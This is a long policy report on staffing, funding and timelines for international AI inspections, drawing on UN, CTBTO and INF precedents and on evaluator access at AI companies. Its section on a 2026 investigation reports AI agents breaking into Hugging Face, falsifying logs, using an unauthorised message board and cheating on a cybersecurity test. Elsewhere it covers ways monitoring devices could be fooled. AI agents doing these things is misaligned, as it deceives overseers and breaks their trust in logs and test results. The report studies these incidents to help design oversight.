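Some much smaller UN teams promise to arrive within days. Since 2008 the UN has had a standby team of mediation advisers, specialists in subjects such as ceasefires and constitutions, who can join peace talks within about 72 hours. The team usually has fewer than ten members. They work full time on contracts of about a year, so no other employer has to release them.

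The UN's disaster assessment teams, created in 1993, can reach a country 12 to 48 hours after it asks for help. They assess the damage and coordinate foreign rescue teams. Their members are mostly emergency managers who work regular jobs between disasters. They train beforehand, and their governments or organisations agree to release them and generally cover the cost.

The two systems deal with the employer in different ways, but both can work quickly. They send only a few people, usually to governments that want them. An AI inspectorate could use either system for its advance team, provided the inspected state had already agreed to visas and access.

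### Inspectors for a treaty that is not in force

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, trains inspectors even though they cannot carry out inspections until the treaty enters into force. If it does, any member will be able to request an inspection when it suspects a nuclear test. A 51-member council will have four days to decide, and approval will require at least 30 votes in favour. The inspectors will have to arrive within six days of the request.

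The CTBTO draws its inspectors from experts nominated by governments, many from national laboratories and geological institutes, instead of keeping a permanent inspectorate. It trains them while they keep their jobs, then tests them in field exercises.

The exercise in Jordan in November and December 2014 was the largest the CTBTO had held. The scenario began with a seismic signal and traces of a radioactive gas in the imaginary country of Maridia. Forty inspectors, the usual maximum under the treaty, searched 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for evidence of an explosion. They used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*. A real inspection could last 130 days, but the exercise allowed 30, so the teams worked 12 to 14 hours a day.

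The exercise involved many more people than the 40 inspectors. The CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) mentions over 200 experts, 150 tonnes of equipment and four years of preparation. Labak, Chiappini and colleagues (2016) counted over 250 experts, perhaps because they included people working in Austria at the same time.

Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* puts the cost of the field exercise at about $10.3 million, counting what the European Union and nine governments gave in kind. That is over $250,000 per inspector, and about as much as the IAEA expected to spend on a year of extra monitoring in Iran. The CTBTO paid for the exercise from a fund that members had built up over several years, according to its *High level group observes IFE14's field activities*. The money did not cover all the preparation the inspectors needed,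 since they had already practised particular techniques in smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary.

After the exercise, the head of the CTBTO said that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, was more careful. He said in a preliminary assessment, reported by Inter Press Service, that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had improved on the previous large one, in Kazakhstan in 2008, and on three smaller ones since.

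The exercise is better evidence of how well inspectors worked together than of how fast they could assemble. Participants had years to arrange leave from their jobs, and the organisers had as long to gather the equipment. Jordan had competed with other countries to host the exercise, whereas a government accused of a secret nuclear test would be much less welcoming. In a real inspection, some of the 40 best inspectors might also be unavailable. An unannounced call-up, in which the CTBTO asked everyone on its roster whether they could leave within three days, would be a cheaper test of the roster.

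### Money before a budget

People who are ready to leave still need flights, insurance and contracts. Each UN peacekeeping mission has its own budget, which the General Assembly may approve months after the Security Council creates the mission. In the meantime, the Assembly lets the Secretary-General commit a limited amount if its budget advisory committee agrees first. In 1994 the Assembly set the limit at $50 million for each Council decision to start or expand a mission, and in 2010 it raised the limit to $100 million.

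A new mission needs cash as well as permission to spend, so the UN also has a Peacekeeping Reserve Fund, which the Assembly created in 1992 with $150 million. A mission borrows from the fund and repays it when member states pay their shares of the mission's budget. The mission in Darfur cost well over $1 billion in its first year, so $100 million would have lasted about a month. The same amount could fund a few hundred AI inspectors for a year or more.

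The UN also buys some equipment in advance, because ordering it after the Council's vote could take longer than the 90-day deployment target. In 2002 the Assembly approved about $140 million for a stockpile in Brindisi, Italy, enough to start one complex mission. Missions that take equipment from it pay for the replacements. If a second large mission started in the same year, much of the stock might already be gone.

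An AI inspectorate under the UN might not qualify for any of these arrangements. In 2010 the UN introduced measures to speed up deployment but excluded special political missions from several of them. These missions are mostly civilian operations, such as teams of mediators or monitors, and AI inspectors would resemble them more than peacekeeping forces. UN officials proposed alternatives in 2011, but Chen reports that member states could not agree on them and instead added an agenda item and an annual report. Governments that wanted an AI inspectorate to use the reserve fund or the stockpile would need to provide for this in the text that created it.

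Humanitarian agencies have a simpler arrangement, the Central Emergency Response Fund, which has made grants since 2006. Donors pay into it before anyone knows where the next disaster will be, and the UN's humanitarian chief can approve grants within days without a new vote. By contrast, the OPCW and the UN had to open trust funds for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons after the work had begun. The emergency fund's weakness is that contributions are voluntary. In 2016 the General Assembly endorsed a target of $1 billion a year, but donors have regularly given much less.

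### When approved money does not arrive

Compulsory contributions can also go unpaid. In July 2025 the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.38 billion for the year to June 2026, but some member states did not pay their full share. By October the Secretary-General had told every mission to cut its spending by 15% of its annual budget, according to Global Issues' *Funding crisis forces deep cuts to UN peacekeeping missions*.

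UN officials expected the 15% budget cut to remove about 25% of soldiers, police and civilian staff. The staff cut was larger because part of the year had already passed, and savings of 25% have to last about seven months to add up to 15% of an annual budget. Missions that had taken years to build up had to send thousands of people home.

The reserve fund was far too small to prevent this. Fifteen percent of the budget is about $800 million, more than five times the $150 million the fund started with. A reserve can cover the weeks between a decision and the first payments, but it cannot make up for the missing money when a large contributor stops paying.

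This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the United States and China must together pay roughly half of the UN's peacekeeping budget. If an AI inspectorate divided its costs in a similar way, the two governments it most needed to inspect could weaken it by paying late, without refusing any inspector entry. The parties could reduce this risk by depositing a year or two of the inspectorate's costs when they sign. UNMOVIC's share of Iraq's oil revenue gave it similar protection.

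### Paying people to wait

An unused roster loses value as people change jobs, clearances expire and equipment breaks. The UN therefore reinspects rapid deployment units after two budget years, and it may ask governments to certify each year that the units are still ready. Two years would probably be too long for AI specialists, whose knowledge goes out of date faster. They might need retraining every year, and those who examine models perhaps more often.

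A roster need not be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including salary and overheads. Paying 100 specialists for one month of training and exercises each year would cost about $3.3 million, compared with $40 million to employ them all full time. But specialists on the roster would still work for their usual employers, which may refuse to release them at a busy time and may be companies that the inspectorate has to check.

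SHIRBRIG's experience suggests funding a small permanent core first. Its staff of up to 20 officers in Copenhagen helped start several missions, but most of the thousands of troops promised were not deployed. An AI inspectorate could employ a few planners, lawyers and technical staff, and draw most of its inspectors from a roster, as UNMOVIC did.

Governments may still object to paying for a mission they have not approved, partly because control over money lets them influence the mission's size and purpose. They may also fear that once a team exists, it will be harder to vote against sending it. These worries helped to defeat the strategic reserve in 1995, and for years afterwards UN members discouraged planning without specific authority. States can overcome such doubts, as they did with the test-ban treaty. They have paid for preparations since the 1990s without knowing whether the treaty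 will ever take effect. But they had at least agreed on a text, so the CTBTO knew how many inspectors to train and what the inspectors could do.

Before any AI agreement is drafted, the money would more likely come from a few interested governments, as it did for SHIRBRIG. That would be quicker to arrange, but SHIRBRIG was resented as a Western club, and China could reasonably reject a roster that the United States and its allies had chosen, trained and paid for. If the founders invited Chinese specialists to the first training course, they would lose some time agreeing on what to teach but would have a better chance of later sending the team to a Chinese data centre.

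## What AI verification proposals assume about time

American and Chinese officials have started to discuss the risks of AI, but neither government has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors in. Some researchers propose putting inspectors inside data centres and AI companies as soon as governments agree to it, while others think a serious agreement has to wait for better monitoring technology.

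### What the United States and China have agreed

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reported that only China at first presented the talks as a formal result of the summit, and warned that concerns over access and verification could hinder them.

In late September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and the Chinese government promised it in November. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections.

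US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue that month.

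Inspectors could do little to verify the military understanding, even if it were in writing. They would need to see how each country's commanders use AI, and both governments would guard that information more closely than any commercial data centre.

The incident channel is more likely to need staff. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. He expected this to need "some technical staff", perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. These staff would receive reports but have no right to enter a site.

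Such an office could still become useful to an inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran its INF inspections from a similar communications office. American and Chinese incident staff would already have secure lines, clearances and counterparts they knew by name. But they would not have inspectors, whereas the Soviet Union had plenty of missile officers to send.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current US-China relationship allows. Events in the weeks before the Shenzhen meeting supported his view. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US is trying to stop Chinese companies from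 using American chips remotely, so it is unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect those chips in person soon.

### The call for a UN institution

On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union initially signed. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification", and convene governments when AI systems reach certain capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

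The phrase "enable verification" does not specify whether the institution would have inspectors. It could employ its own, like the IAEA, or it could approve laboratories and testing methods and leave inspections to governments. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) interprets the call as a request for a body modeled on the IAEA that verifies compliance. The call is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

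Governments would therefore have to explore the idea, negotiate a founding text and bring it into force before a UN inspectorate could hire anybody. The first inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention took place more than four years after the treaty was signed. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign the call, so the inspectorate might begin with no right to enter the data centres that matter most.

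The signatories also want companies to submit to mandatory testing before releasing a model, with qualified outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They could move faster on this request because any government can require such testing under its own law. Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, and if they trained evaluators for domestic use, those evaluators could later fill part of an international roster.

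### A draft treaty with inspectors beside the chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would postpone such AI, possibly for decades. A council of the United States and China would govern the treaty at first, a technical body would coordinate verification, and other countries would join over time.

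The draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

These limits determine how quickly inspectors would have to notice a violation. The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the number of chips times the speed of each chip. The table assumes that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves half of that in practice.

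| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years |
| 1,600 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

Real runs would take somewhat longer, because large groups of chips lose time exchanging data. Even so, a large data centre could complete a banned run overnight. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which 100,000 H100s could perform in less than a day on these assumptions.

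An inspector who visited a site housing AI chips once a month would miss almost everything. INF inspectors could make periodic visits because a missile takes a long time to build and is hard to hide once it exists. For AI, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips at first. The closest INF precedent is the round-the-clock monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory. An AI inspectorate would not work properly until it could keep somebody at every monitored site, which could be much later than its first inspection.

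If inspectors took 206 days to arrive, as they did after the INF Treaty was signed, a company with 1,600 unmonitored H100s could finish 14 banned training runs before anybody checked. That many H100s would cost about $50 million at the 2025 price.

Some of the work could start sooner because it does not depend on new inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police, which already have staff and budgets, find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. But each government would be searching its own territory, and one that wanted to cheat would not look very hard. The draft therefore also protects independent efforts by the United States and China to check on each other.

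Scher and colleagues' plan starts with inspectors, but they expect to need fewer inspections later as hardware gradually takes over part of the work. They want engineers to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. Better mechanisms would also let companies use their chips for more purposes without an inspector's approval.

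The draft also depends on how fast other countries join. By its estimate, a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause, and somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint US-Chinese pause. If the agreement reached the rest of the world as slowly as the chemical weapons treaty took effect, somebody else would catch up before it got there. Scher and colleagues propose building the agreement in stages, which would at least let the two largest developers begin without waiting for other countries.

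A late start would weaken the limits on training compute. Algorithms improve, so a model trained with 10^24 operations will be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect than one trained with the same amount today. Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to find and watch smaller groups of chips, and there are many more of those.

### Inspectors inside the companies

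Another proposal, which AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls whole-lab inspection, would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of how the company uses its chips, but they could not change anything.

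The argument that inspections could start quickly is that companies already collect most of the information inspectors would need. According to AI Frontiers, they log their experiments to track computing costs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Giving inspectors access could be as simple as creating accounts that can read these systems, with no need for new devices or modified chips.

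Inspectors with this access could check detailed rules, which they could not do by counting chips alone. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, they would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out what each is for. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or confirm that a data centre runs only existing models.

Some of these rules would take longer to check than others. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could allow further training that makes a model safer but block training that makes it much more capable. Inspectors would have to measure the model's safety and capabilities before and after the training. METR's tests typically take one to two weeks per model, so if a company produced a new version every week, either a queue would soon form or inspectors would have to use quicker, less reliable tests.

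The volume of records is a larger difficulty, because a company with thousands of employees and many more AI agents produces far more text than a team of inspectors can read. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors search it with AI, including the company's own agents. This would save a great deal of time, but the company would control any of its own agents used to look for its violations.

AI systems may also interfere with the records. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Inspectors who relied on logs could therefore be misled even when the company was honest. They would want copies of the logs that neither the company's staff nor its agents could alter, and setting those up would take longer than creating accounts.

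As a rough indication of the pace, METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the company had agreed to it. Foreign government inspectors would probably be less welcome, and they would also have to learn how each company organises its work before they could tell which records were missing.

The proposal's main advantage for timing is that a government could start inspections at home. The United States could place its own inspectors in American companies under domestic law, then offer China a reciprocal arrangement. According to AI Frontiers, China would have a strong incentive to accept if AI were causing serious instability by then. The American inspectors would already have months of practice, much as INF teams rehearsed at American missile bases before they flew to Moscow. They would also know how to escort Chinese inspectors through an American company.

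AI Frontiers suggests that if either government refused or later withdrew access, the other could respond with export controls, cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of the chip supply. Talks could continue under export controls, but probably not after sabotage, judging by Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites.

### Can people stand in for missing hardware?

Most of the proposals have something that could start early and something that would take longer.

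| Proposal | What could start early | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Physical access to chips, and a search for chips by national agencies | Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips |
| AI Frontiers | Access to companies' records, offices and employees | More sophisticated monitoring technology |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Chip security features, network devices and power sensors |
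| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Tracking of chips and electricity by governments | A new international organisation |

Sources disagree about how useful the early checks are. AI Frontiers argues that they are enough for a slowdown and that only political will is missing. Scher and colleagues similarly believe their own agreement would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out now.

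Others put the technology first. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. AI Frontiers responds that inspectors could do the job. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* treats the request as a reason to build verification technology, which could let both countries slow down "without having to naively trust one another".

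One argument for waiting is that an inspector who can read a company's code and messages learns how it builds its models, and may pass that on to a rival. Ideally, a device would confirm that a company is keeping to the agreement and reveal nothing else. AI Frontiers disagrees with the sceptics but reports their view that such devices are years from being reliable. A government that wanted to cheat could feed them fake work, extract the secret keys that a chip uses to prove its identity, or flip individual bits with a laser.

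AI Frontiers replies that admitting inspectors would change little because the secrets are not safe anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks.

That reply is only partly convincing. An inspector with full access could see everything and ask for an explanation, while a spy gets only what one source can reach and never knows what is missing. The country that is ahead also has more to lose. American officials act as if the US still has a lead, and Bessent said in November that US companies needed to keep it. Scher and colleagues are more candid about the risk. They list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement and argue that the danger justifies accepting them.

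The other objection to relying on people is that inspectors can be deceived. Employees can lie in interviews, and the IAEA's routine inspections missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. An AI company could similarly show inspectors an orderly office and do its banned research in another building.

AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would compare many sources. A company that hid a large training run would have to alter its job records, messages and electricity data consistently, and hundreds of employees would have to keep quiet. To find a separate hidden project, governments would ask the few companies that make advanced chips for their production and sales records, then look for chips that were not in any declared data centre. Satellite images and electricity use would be a further check.

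This answer is stronger than the one about secrets, at least for large projects, but it works less well as the amounts get smaller. If sales records were accurate to 1% and a country had a million advanced chips, 10,000 could go missing within the margin of error. On the earlier assumptions, that many H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a little over two days. Chips sold before record-keeping improved would be the hardest to trace.

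Past inspectorates provide evidence for both sides. Chemical weapons inspectors did useful work in 1997 before the analyser designed to protect companies' secrets was ready. But under the INF Treaty, inspectors needed a radiation detector to tell some banned missiles from permitted ones, and extra staff could not have replaced it.

What inspectors can do without new hardware depends on the rule they are enforcing. They could confirm within days that a company had disconnected a row of chips. With accurate records and enough access, they could probably confirm that a company was not openly running a huge training job. They would struggle to prove that nobody had hidden a small banned job among thousands of permitted ones. Reliable monitoring devices would help most with this last task.

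The two constraints also affect each other. Governments refuse access partly because it would expose secrets, so a device that protected secrets would make agreement politically easier. If a crisis frightened governments enough, they might also accept exposure they would reject today. As of December 2026, they appear far from that point. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

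Political will, however, can change much faster than technology. In 2002, Iraq went from refusing inspectors to accepting them within weeks. If the American and Chinese governments changed their minds about AI that quickly, they would have no time to invent and test a secure monitoring device, and would have to use the devices that already existed and whatever inspectors they could find.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, take a position between the two camps. The group, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, published the paper five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They treat verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. They also warn that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before both countries could accept them.

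Shih and colleagues pay particular attention to research that both sides can trust, which could save time later. Inspected governments want to examine any foreign device before they let it near a sensitive site, and in the chemical weapons case some kept restricting equipment that members had already approved. If American and Chinese engineers had tested a device together, each government would have fewer reasons to delay it at the border. The two sides could arrange such tests through the dialogue that began in September, since Bessent already expects it to cover how each side evaluates models.

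### Deadlines without inspectors

Both camps leave out much of what delayed earlier missions. AI Frontiers says whole-lab inspection could probably begin quickly at home after a political shock, but it gives no number of inspectors, budget or date. It compares the task to counting nuclear warheads by hand. The American inspectors who did that kind of work in 1988 had almost seven months to prepare after the treaty was signed, and most already worked for the government.

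The claim that inspections would be cheap is easier to accept. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. If an AI specialist cost $400,000 a year, as in the earlier example, 100 of them would cost $40 million a year, or about 1.3% of the price of the chips. Governments could easily afford that, but someone would need the authority to spend the money before any inspectors could be hired.

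A short treaty deadline would not solve this. If an agreement took effect on signature and gave governments 120 days to register their AI chips and move the smaller clusters into monitored facilities, an inspectorate starting from nothing would probably miss the deadline. The American INF agency needed 168 days from the president's order to its first inspection. Governments might well miss the deadline too, as most did with their chemical weapons declarations in 1997.

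The order of events would matter as much as the total time. If companies moved their chips before inspectors arrived, nobody from the other side could confirm where the chips had been or whether all of them had arrived, so inspectors would have to reconstruct this from invoices and shipping documents. A small advance team could reduce the problem by recording serial numbers at the largest sites in the first weeks and sealing equipment before it moved. The treaty would need to give that team access from the first day, and the team would have to be chosen before then.

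A new international organisation of the kind Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend would find a 120-day deadline even harder to meet, because it would also need a head, a budget and employment rules. National teams could do the first checks while the organisation recruited. This would work for the United States and China, which have intelligence agencies and AI specialists. Most other governments would have few people to contribute and might not accept findings that came only from the two countries whose companies had the most to hide.

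## Who would inspect AI facilities, and a worked timetable

The United States and China could send national teams for the first AI inspections, but they would have to find the staff. Most inspectors would not need to be AI specialists. They could count chips by checking serial numbers against a list, or watch a loading dock, without knowing anything about machine learning. Specialists are essential for reading code and working out what a training run was for.

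### The jobs and the skills they need

| Job | What inspectors would do | Does it need AI specialists? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Compare serial numbers with the declared inventory | No, after short training |
| Securing sites | Seal equipment, install cameras and watch what enters and leaves | No |
| Reading logs and code | Find out what each large computing job was for | Yes |
| Interviewing staff | Ask researchers and technicians what they work on | At least one per team |
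| Interpreting | Translate conversations, documents and notes in code | No, but interpreters need the technical vocabulary |
| Analysing data | Compare declarations with chip sales, electricity use and satellite images | A few |

Counting chips is the job closest to what nuclear inspectors already do. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. Nuclear plants give the agency an itemised list of their material, and a data centre could similarly list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as hard to introduce now because no central body has the power to demand such a list. An agreement could create that power. The inspectors would need only modest skills.

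Some of the data analysis could begin before an agreement. The IAEA has software that collects news, scientific papers and other public material twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day sorting the results. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build an AI version without any government's consent.

The hardest job would probably be checking that companies use only approved training methods. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow medium-sized training runs only with methods on an approved list. Inspectors would have to recognise a method that nobody had published, possibly in code that the company had written to look ordinary. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research the treaty would restrict. Inspectors would want to interview those people, and the inspectorate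 would need to hire some of them.

### Who is available now

Several governments employ people who test advanced AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union has its AI Office. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is mainly a network of existing institutions. None of these bodies exists mainly to inspect data centres.

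By 2025, roughly two years after it began as a government taskforce, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. It had added about one specialist a week on average, while the OSCE's mission in Ukraine added about 31 monitors a week in its first two months. If Britain lent a tenth of the institute's specialists to an inspectorate, that would be about ten people.

Independent evaluators have more relevant experience, because they have worked inside AI companies. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information on how they used and monitored those models. A small organisation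 can evidently examine more than one company within a couple of months. These companies had volunteered, though, and they decided which of their secrets METR could publish.

Evaluators have much less experience with Chinese companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks the organization's past assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement. METR's staff know how to work in an American AI company's offices, but a Chinese company would probably need time to get used to having them there.

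### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a test of how fast outsiders could investigate an AI company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They focused on what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

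The report was public by 27 August, when *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised it. That was 45 days after the period under investigation ended. By then the team had found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat.

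The three-person team had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days, which was far too little time to read everything. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered much worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Newer systems may do better, but an inspectorate shouldn't assume that AI can replace the specialists it fails to hire.

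The investigators said OpenAI redacted little that mattered to the conclusions. But the break-in was already public, so OpenAI stood to gain from a credible outside account. A company hiding a violation would not have invited anyone back.

### From pledge to access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day.

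| Date in 2026 | Days after the pledges | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | 6 | Anthropic names Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as a partner |
| 5 October | 23 | Both companies still want strict control over what evaluators publish |
| 15 October | 33 | Anthropic says it has started giving a METR team access |
| 16 November | 65 | OpenAI announces agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |

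The September date for Faculty comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which said many details were still unsettled. The METR date comes from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. An inspector with this access, the most generous of these arrangements, still could not check whether a company had trained a model only with approved methods, because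 Scher and colleagues count architectures among the methods.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, Transluce's project will last six weeks, and METR will begin with a single large training run. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

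The 65-day figure for OpenAI measures the time to an announcement, not to the evaluators' arrival. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that Apollo's project had no known start date when Apollo announced it.

The companies and the evaluators spent much of this delay negotiating terms. Recruitment and travel explain little of it, because the evaluators already existed and needed no visas. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. If willing companies need one or two months to agree terms with evaluators they chose themselves, two rival governments would probably need longer. The INF Treaty avoided most of this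 delay by putting the inspectors' rights in its protocol.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. That is about 4 to 38 times as much. They give no source for either range, so these figures are only a rough guide.

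The pay gap affects only some of the jobs. An inspectorate could hire people to count chips and guard gates at ordinary international salaries. If it needed 50 specialists and paid each $500,000 instead of $130,000, it would spend an extra $18.5 million a year. Governments could afford that, though an organisation with a fixed pay scale might find it awkward to pay an engineer more than its director.

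Borrowing specialists from companies would avoid the pay problem but create conflicts of interest, which already affect voluntary evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided.

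A government-funded inspectorate would not depend on the companies in this way, but its specialists might still own shares in them or hope to work for them later. It could require inspectors to sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected, though both rules would make recruitment harder.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. An agreement could forbid companies to punish staff for answering inspectors' questions, although a dismissed employee might struggle to prove that this was the reason.

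### Clearance and acceptance

A security clearance shows only that an inspector's own government trusts them. American inspectors would need one to read US intelligence about Chinese data centres, but China would not accept it as a reason to admit them. A new clearance can take months, and often takes longer for people with relatives or past jobs abroad. Many AI researchers have such ties, including some who speak both English and Chinese and would make the most useful inspectors.

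The inspected state could also refuse particular people or visits. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council of the United States and China must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either government could apparently block one on its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having unusual patterns in computing data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another. The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual.

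### How many inspectors

All the calculations from here on are illustrations, not forecasts, and readers can replace the assumptions with their own.

Keeping one post occupied day and night takes about five people. A week has 168 hours, so covering it would take 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave, illness and training take up 15% of their time, the number rises to 4.9.

Suppose each large data centre has two such posts, one to watch what goes in and out and the other to check seals, cameras and the list of computing jobs. A team of four AI specialists covers five sites during office hours. Headquarters staff, including interpreters and data analysts, add another 20%.

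| Large sites | Day-and-night staff | AI specialists | Headquarters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 16 | 43 | 259 |
| 60 | 600 | 48 | 130 | 778 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 216 | 1,296 |

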